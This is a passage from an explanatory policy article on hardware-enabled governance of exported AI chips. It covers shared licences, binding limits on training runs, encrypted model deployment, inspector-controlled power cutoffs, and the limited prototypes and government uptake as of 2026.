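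A licence from any one of several states works better for stolen or missing chips. An importer that has reported a theft loses nothing if every issuer refuses to license those chips. It also gains a way to prove that it hasn't moved them to a secret data centre, a difficulty Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". Governments that disagree about sanctions might still agree to disable chips held by a terrorist group.

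**Limits on large training runs** could use what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner of the chips chooses a rule, such as a maximum size for training runs, and locks it in for a fixed period. Other states can verify the commitment, and the owner can't end it early. When the period ends, the restriction lifts, whereas chips on an operating licence stop working when the licence ends. Suppose an importer commits its chips for a year and promises to renew three months before the end. If it doesn't renew, Washington has three months' warning, during which the rule still applies and it can hold back new shipments. The importer would need to be sure that nobody else could impose a commitment on its chips.

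A FlexHEG could also help when the supplier worries that an AI model will be stolen. A developer could send an encrypted model that runs only on particular chips abroad. The foreign state could use the model privately, and the developer could not withdraw it. The developer would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards.

Enforcers can also stop chips without remote control. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut the power to a data centre that inspectors already monitor. An importer could probably accept this more easily, because somebody would have to do it inside the building, where the host government would see it and could object. Ansari makes a similar point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants with the host states' consent but can't disable them remotely.

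### What exists in 2026

Engineers have built only parts of these designs. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements could help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but the prototype doesn't test shared licences or voting between processors. In April 2026 Ansari judged that FlexHEG reports still required research and development. Ansari's least mature category, ideas with no prototype, included requiring several parties to approve a training run. Ansari also found that nobody had designed shared authority over disablement in detail.

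Sealed enclosures exist for much smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. AI chips give off much more heat, which makes them harder to seal. Petrie and colleagues said no existing standard for tamper protection suited AI chips, and recommended that governments help develop one.

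Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their estimates make that look unlikely for hardware built into the chip. They expected it to take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker started work until the new chips replaced older ones in frontier AI development. If Nvidia started in January 2027, the replacement would come between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such version in under two years. The device could be the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre, because a company other than the chipmaker can supply it.

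No government appears to have endorsed shared licences, a guaranteed minimum of computing or the other limits for exported chips. ARIA, a British public body, commissioned studies, but that doesn't commit Britain to adopting their proposals. Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export rules, such as the security requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule, would create demand for the technology, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule. The Chip Security Act may create new demand for location checks, but its June text would not require Washington to share control of them.
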